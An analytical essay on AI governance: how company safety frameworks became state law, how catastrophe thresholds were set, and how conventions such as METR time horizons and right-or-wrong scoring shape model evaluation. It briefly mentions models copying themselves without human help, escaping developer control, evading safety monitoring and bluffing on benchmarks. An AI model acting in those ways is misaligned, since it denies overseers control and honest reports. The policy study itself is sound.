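For some systems the delay will last much longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, once a company has lawfully sold a single unit, it can keep selling the same model under the exemption. Under the original dates, hiring software launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. It can now stay exempt after December 2027 until its design changes significantly.

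Developers update most software often, so many exemptions may not last. But the rule gives a company a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make a system fairer or safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but systems used by private employers and lenders have no final deadline.

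## Company safety frameworks that became legal duties

The EU's duties for developers of the most capable models, and the state laws based on 10^26 operations, rely on safety frameworks, which AI companies began writing for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By July 2026, three states had passed laws requiring one, and Anthropic had rewritten its own framework and dropped the central promise.

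### The first frameworks

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, which it modeled loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level combined a dangerous capability, a test for it, and the protections a model with that capability would need. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2.

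A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone could deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it passed half the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic would then need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model. It could not release the model until expert testers had searched for catastrophic risks and found none. If its models improved faster than its protections, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

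Anthropic credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit testing group now called METR, with developing the general idea. Anthropic left the levels above 3 undefined, because any definition would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". But it promised to write the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model, and to do the same for each higher level.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It kept the sequence of defining a capability, testing for it and adding protections, but rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said it would release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

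### From promises to statutes

The British government was already urging companies to adopt such policies, and Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like every frontier developer to do so. In May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, test their models against those thresholds, and publish how they would respond. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

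CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, counts 20 signatories and suggests that the text reflects weeks of negotiation with them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no authority could enforce the promises.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, its author introduced SB 53 in 2025, which kept the requirement for a safety framework but dropped the other three. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds, reduces risks, protects its models from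 theft, and responds to incidents, and must then do what it has described.

The EU instead set broad duties in the AI Act for models with systemic risk, including duties on cybersecurity. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the Code but must still meet the duties.

The Code also requires a framework but is more specific than SB 53 about what a company must do. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

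New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). It would also have required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters, according to Lawfare. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. An audit requirement had also been removed, after what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as months of negotiations with heavy industry influence.

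Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which otherwise closely follows the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", lists any significant deviations, and assesses its internal controls.

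The three states copied the document and the procedures around it, but not the promise to pause, which had been the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy and of the Seoul commitments.

### How Anthropic changed its own policy

Anthropic has meanwhile revised its policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records what it altered, and these are the main changes:

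| Version | Dropped or weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests fixed in advance; full testing every three months (now every six) | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programs |
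| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security against sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause whatever competitors do | Public safety goals; regular reports on the overall risk |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | A power for Anthropic's oversight trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Access to fully unredacted risk reports for all regular staff (now at least 200 employees) | A duty to disclose when a public report has redactions |

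Some of these changes resulted directly from trouble meeting the earlier commitments. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed and lower-quality tests.

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections. Anthropic argued that the security standard did not need to cover sophisticated insiders, because the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and people were more likely to get that access by tricking the model than by stealing it. The argument may be sound, but a company invites suspicion when it revises a standard just before having to meet it.

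Version 3.0 made the largest change. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In 2023 it had written nearly the opposite, that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

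Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Competitors would have to share a great deal of information before anyone could establish the second condition.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi criticizes Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic insider posted in a personal capacity, defends the change by arguing that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a contract. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. By its own account, the situation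 it fears, in which a pause would hand the lead to less careful rivals, "has not yet arisen".

The new policy is also stricter in some respects. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and some reports will cover models it uses only internally. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether the company has followed the policy's procedures.

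Other developers have revised their frameworks too. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

### What the laws hold in place

In December 2025, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. It did so openly, publishing the new policy and its reasons, but SB 53 did not prohibit the change.

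A large developer that materially changes the framework required by SB 53 must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. Anthropic keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Changing the voluntary policy therefore probably does not require a published justification.

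The laws do require a company to follow its published framework until the company changes it, and they prohibit materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. In Illinois, an auditor will check compliance. These rules make the framework's commitments more credible while they are in effect.

These legal duties also make it risky to promise anything precise. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to test its models every three months, and another's says "as appropriate". If both test after three months and three days, only the first has broken the law. So a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. There is no direct evidence yet that any developer has weakened its framework for this reason.

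Company safety frameworks are becoming harder to remove. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary framework designed to match all three state laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, which could make the state laws a national standard in practice.

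The wish for uniformity can also discourage improvements. One objection to the Illinois audit, reported in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, was that it violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework". Illinois added the audit anyway, less than a year after California passed its law without one. So legislators can still add to the shared format, even if they are unlikely to abandon it.

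The format is therefore partly locked in, but developers can still change their safeguards. California's furniture rule had the opposite problem because it locked in a particular test. If legislators had written Anthropic's 2023 tests into law, the law would now require tests that Anthropic considers outdated. But by leaving the safeguards to developers, legislators have left the public without a minimum level of protection that a developer cannot lower on its own.

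### The choice of risks

Nearly all of these documents focus on the same few dangers. Anthropic's 2023 policy named weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously against their developers' intentions. Six weeks later, President Biden's executive order defined the models of most concern as those that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. California's SB 53 uses much the same list and adds serious crimes, such as murder or theft, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. New York and Illinois adopted California's categories.

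Sources differ on how this similarity arose. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. CSIS instead describes the rules as evolving together, because the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups helped write most of them. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped write the EU's Code. On either account, the states' agreement is weak evidence for the list, as it was for the compute threshold.

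The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified its list by arguing that each item used to require expert knowledge. The experts whom Newsom convened had recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. A search engine might help someone find out about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making one.

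This reasoning works well for weapons and cyberattacks. It does not fit loss of control, since no expert could previously do what a model does when it escapes its developer. It also doesn't explain why the list leaves out manipulation, which is a marginal risk too. The same analysis cites studies in which chatbots persuaded people better than humans did, especially when the chatbots had personal information about them, and warns that a few powerful actors could use chatbots to influence large numbers of people. Legislators may have left manipulation out to avoid a fight over free speech, since courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected, but the analysis does not give this as the reason.

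The EU made a different choice. According to Maldonado, the four risks in the EU's Code are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code also directs companies to look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights. The EU included manipulation three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion and two months before Google DeepMind added manipulation. The Code may have influenced Google DeepMind, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

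People who start from harms that have already occurred list different risks. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a group that included experts from Chinese technology companies, universities and international organizations. Their paper, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, describes crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they have already caused considerable harm. It describes catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood, and recommends testing for them before release.

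Both approaches are defensible. A law about catastrophes has to cover events that have not happened yet, while other laws already deal with some everyday harms. As Maldonado points out, discrimination and surveillance depend more on how people use a system than on how its developer built it. But the choice affects where developers direct their effort, since a company will study most carefully the risks it must report on.

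### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The American laws also have to say how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, and the figures have changed repeatedly:

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
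| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended and SB 315, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

Anthropic and the state legislatures now use "catastrophic risk" for events of very different sizes. The states set thresholds at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for damage than those in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic has since moved toward larger events, and its current policy gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It leaves the statutory definition to its compliance documents.

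The states' thresholds also changed inconsistently. The damage threshold doubled between SB 1047 and SB 53, so fewer costly accidents qualify. A cyberattack that caused $700 million in damage and hurt nobody would have met SB 1047's threshold but does not meet SB 53's. But according to CSIS, the final text of SB 53 lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, and the other states followed.

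The Assembly committee presents the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as following from the experts' advice on marginal risk. But marginal risk concerns whether AI makes a disaster more likely than older technology did, which doesn't help determine how many deaths count as a disaster. The committee gives no other reason for the thresholds where it sets out the definition.

The figures are roughly consistent. Federal transportation officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, which puts 50 deaths at about $650 million and 100 deaths at about $1.3 billion. The $1 billion figure for damage falls between the two. The match may be a coincidence, since this calculation leaves out serious injuries, which SB 53 counts equally with deaths.

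Other parts of the definition may matter more than the numbers. The harm must arise from a single incident. Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI's chatbot contributed to her son's suicide. If a chatbot contributed to 200 separate suicides, no single incident would reach 50 people. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which is easier to satisfy than the RAISE Act's original standard. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the original required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

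As with the compute threshold, an arbitrary figure does limited damage while the duties are light. A developer that studies whether its model could help someone kill 50 people will do much the same work as one that studies whether it could help kill 100. The figure would matter far more if a later law used the same definition to determine which models a developer may release or when it must pay damages. Legislators who borrow the figure will find little evidence in the record on whether it suits that use.

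### Making law from existing practice

The case for building on company frameworks is mainly practical. Developers had already written them, so legislators knew the duty was feasible, and companies could comply quickly. Anthropic argued that such a law formalizes "achievable transparency practices" without prescribing technical methods that may soon be out of date. The law also stops a company from gaining an advantage by publishing nothing.

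The political record supports this argument. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored company practice became law. Lawfare defends the modest laws, arguing that the likely alternative is a worse law or none.

Supporters can also point to companies' experience with the format, which shows that developers can write frameworks, run tests and publish reports. But nobody has shown that these frameworks prevent catastrophes, and Anthropic now calls its earlier lists of required safeguards "overly rigid". CSIS quotes a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

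The main objection to turning company safety frameworks into legal duties is that the regulated companies get to choose the terms. The changes to SB 53 give this objection some support. To answer the bill's opponents, legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and kept developers' assessments of their internal models out of public view. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the amendments that included these changes.

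But the industry was not united, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed even the weakened bill. All three states' laws also require security measures to protect models from theft, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal for legislators had left out. CSIS calls that omission surprising.

Lawyers at Akerman compare Illinois's law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose the facts and investors decide for themselves. An investor who reads about a risk can refuse to buy the shares, but most of the people an engineered pathogen would kill have no dealings with the developer, so reading its framework would not protect them. They depend on someone with the power to object, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer.

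An auditor could object on their behalf if the law allowed it to judge the safeguards themselves. Under SB 315, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the Great American AI Act would direct licensed auditors to also assess whether a developer's measures are adequate, though the draft would not force companies to follow their advice. In exchange, states would have to accept a three-year freeze on their own laws. The auditors would also need tests they could trust to measure dangerous capabilities, and developers still design many of those tests.

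## Evaluation conventions for AI models

Evaluation conventions are shared habits, not required by law, in how people test, score or report on AI systems. They affect auditors and legislators, who have to rely on tests to find out what a model can do. Some conventions are easier to revise than statutes because changing them takes no vote, but others have outlived several generations of tests.

### Why benchmarks wear out faster than scoring rules

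A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how top scores rose from 43.9 percent to about 90 percent, after which companies stopped reporting them.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went through the same cycle in little over a year. When Epoch AI launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to show which is better.

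Benchmark saturation inconveniences nearly everyone, because it makes it harder for developers to show that a new model beats the last one and for researchers to measure the difference. Anyone can publish a harder benchmark without permission, and developers have a reason to adopt it.

A flawed way of scoring rarely causes an obvious failure, so it can pass from one benchmark to the next. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, offers up to ten answer choices instead of four. But like MMLU, it gives no credit for answering "I don't know."

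### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the testing group that helped develop the idea behind company safety frameworks, wanted a scale that could compare models released years apart. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the one file of a certain type from a list of four, took seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

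"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" fitted a curve for each of 13 models, relating the model's chance of success at a task to how long the task takes a person. The chance is high for short tasks and falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models then available, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

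A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* repeats the misunderstanding METR tries to correct, saying METR found that one of Anthropic's models "could work for" at least 16 hours.

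### Why 50 percent?

A simplified curve shows how much the choice of a 50 percent success rate matters. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50 percent horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, so let *h* be 27. The 80 percent horizon is the value of *t* at which 1/(1 + *t*/27) equals 0.8, which is 6.75 hours.

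| Chance of success | Longest task on the simplified curve |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 hours |
| 80 percent | 6.75 hours |
| 90 percent | 3 hours |
| 99 percent | 16 minutes |

This curve is only an illustration, because METR fits a different steepness for each model. The real gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is usually wider. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 percent ones, compared with a quarter on this curve. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent, almost a fourteenfold difference. After METR corrected a calculation mistake the next month, the 50 percent estimate was about 12 hours.

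There is a good statistical reason to use 50 percent, which is that small errors in the measured success rate change the horizon less there than at high success rates. On the simplified curve, measuring 49 percent instead of 50 moves the horizon from 27 hours to 28.1, while measuring 98 percent instead of 99 roughly doubles it, from 16 minutes to 33. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could change a lot if a few of them were faulty.

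A 50 percent success threshold is convenient for statisticians but may not suit someone deciding how far to trust a model. A company that wants software to run its payroll unattended needs a much higher success rate. A criminal who can try repeatedly may need a lower one, since three independent attempts with even odds would succeed at least once 87.5 percent of the time. In practice, retrying helps less. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

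The 50 percent success threshold is a reasonable choice for measuring trends, particularly since METR finds a very similar trend at 80 percent. Writers use it in headlines more out of habit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart, and notes that Transformer regularly cites it too. METR already publishes both time horizons, so writers could easily quote the 80 percent figure as well.

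### How firm the numbers are

The scale's accuracy depends on the human times behind it, which vary with who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR mostly uses people without prior knowledge of a project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

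*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. METR averages only successful attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

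The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon. If a law applied to models with a horizon of 24 hours, a systematic error of that size could put the true figure anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

A weakness of the trend is that two doublings of the time horizon at different points on the scale may represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

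METR has readily revised its method. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January update that enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, because the tasks were better, not because the model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR also faced an unusual obstacle to changing its measure, because companies had withdrawn some of the models it had tested before. Partly for this reason, the update produced new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models. For the oldest models, METR had to join estimates from the earlier tasks to the new ones. Each model that is retired makes it harder to change the measure without breaking the historical series, and much of the chart's usefulness comes from that series.

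Long tasks posed a bigger problem. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the tasks were nearly saturated by March 2026, and that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November report introduced longer tasks and some that require judgment. On tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimization tasks.

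Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon in programming is little evidence of how a model would do on a 27-hour job whose result is hard to judge.

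Maintaining the scale will also get more expensive as tasks get longer. Human attempts in the original study lasted about three hours on average. Timing ten people on a single 27-hour task would take 270 hours of skilled work, and on some tasks there may soon be no one left to compare the models with. METR's convention has lasted mostly on merit so far, and METR can change it at any time, but it may end because people can no longer supply the measurements.

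### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this convention helps explain why language models state plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). They compare the models to students who bluff on an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

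Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each can answer 70 correctly. On the other 30, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and is right one time in five. The first model scores 70. The second scores 76 but also gives 24 false answers. A developer who chose by score would pick the second model.

If each wrong answer lost a point, the guesser's score would fall to 52 and the cautious model would win. Suppose a model has a probability *c* of being right. Under the usual scoring, a guess gets *c* points on average, which is better than the zero points for not answering, no matter how small *c* is. If a wrong answer loses *p* points, a guess gets *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) on average, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). A model should therefore answer only when *c* is above 50 percent if the penalty is 1 point, or above 90 percent if the penalty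 is 9.

Scoring explains only some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also show that the first stage of training produces errors even when the training text contains none. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but it would then score lower on the main benchmarks.

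Right-or-wrong scoring has some merit. It is objective and easy to apply, and it suits tasks like programming, where code either passes its tests or doesn't. Penalizing wrong answers would also require someone to decide how bad a wrong answer is, and a penalty that suits a quiz would be far too low for medical advice. Leaving out the penalty avoids that decision by treating every wrong answer as harmless.

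Kalai and colleagues therefore wanted the leading benchmarks to change their scoring. They expected additional hallucination tests to help little, because developers would still care most about the main rankings. Among the prominent evaluations they reviewed, only WildBench gave even a little credit for expressing uncertainty. Two months later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) listed eight of the most widely cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that none of them gave such credit. In September 2026, Tier 4 of FrontierMath still ranked models by the share of problems they solved.

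The most visible change has been a separate test, AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In its main score, a correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer changes nothing. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

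Two models can give the same number of false answers and have very different hallucination rates. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4. Its hallucination rate is 60 percent, because it answered wrongly on 6 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. A second model that gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54 has a rate of only 10 percent. The main score separates them much better, at 84 for the first and 34 for the second.

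Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent at its maximum effort setting. Fourteen months earlier, three OpenAI researchers had helped write the paper by Kalai and colleagues. In October, Artificial Analysis had measured rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's low rate suggests that developers can choose to train models to decline to answer, whatever the main benchmarks reward. The two higher rates suggest that a separate test has not been enough to make developers do so.

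Of these conventions, right-or-wrong scoring seems the most clearly kept out of habit. The simple remedy of penalizing wrong answers has been public since 2025, but whoever acts first is at a disadvantage. Once a benchmark introduces penalties, its new results can't be compared with its old ones, and a developer whose model declines to answer more often drops in the rankings of every benchmark that hasn't changed.

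### Testing a model just before release

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described how outside experts, including METR's predecessor, had tested the model. That July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before releasing them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, safety frameworks then tied such tests to release decisions.

Release is a natural checkpoint if the main danger is misuse by the public. Before then, only the developer's staff and a few partners can use the model. Afterward, anyone can, and a developer that has made the model downloadable can't take it back.

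The checkpoint comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. A thief can steal an unreleased model, an AI agent can misbehave on a developer's own computers, and staff can use a model to build its successor. Anthropic's first safety policy accounted for some of these dangers by requiring tests at regular intervals during development, but most public evidence still concerns released models. The November horizons, for example, cover only public models.

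机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that charts Anthropic published that December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a public model has a 27-hour horizon, a model three months ahead of it would have a horizon of about 48 hours.

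Public benchmarks can't show how much AI models speed up AI research, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*. That requires evidence from inside the companies. A METR study in November 2026 provided some, and suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But Newsroom America describes the study as heavily redacted, and outsiders have little chance of checking the figure when the company has removed much of the supporting evidence.

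Several proposals in 2026 would have models measured earlier. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic suggested tracking general capability, the ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, where they could verify results for models that nobody else can use. Kaplan's colleague Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

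Amodei's waiting period would move the checkpoint from public release to first internal use, which fits the danger better. It would also give evaluators time they often need, since METR says that measuring a model's time horizon normally takes at least one to two weeks. But companies may resist it more than a delay before release, because it would hold up their own research, whereas a late release mostly delays revenue. Laws could also reinforce the habit of evaluating models at release. California already keeps developers' assessments of their internal models out of public view, so a company can meet the law's public reporting requirements by reporting on the models it releases.

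Testing before release is worth keeping as one checkpoint among several. Treating it as the main one made more sense in 2023, when a company's best model was usually a product it was about to sell.

### A limit on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed another possible convention, common limits on pretraining loss, which developers and researchers are now debating before anyone has adopted it.

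Developers often express this measure of text prediction as perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Its loss would be 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A lower loss means better predictions.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate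 but takes less than five months at the new one.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for limits than training computation, because it also reflects gains in efficiency. Developers can also use loss to compare a new model with all its predecessors, whereas benchmarks can no longer distinguish between models once their scores reach 100 percent.

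Kaplan replied on December 4 with figures showing that models with nearly the same loss can differ in capability. He used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

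GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, much lower than that of the other OpenAI models, but scored only 137. If companies had agreed not to build models with a loss below 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan warns that a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may produce less safe models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's point that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then advance faster when the limit ended.

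Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that they may not, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put much more effort into everything else.

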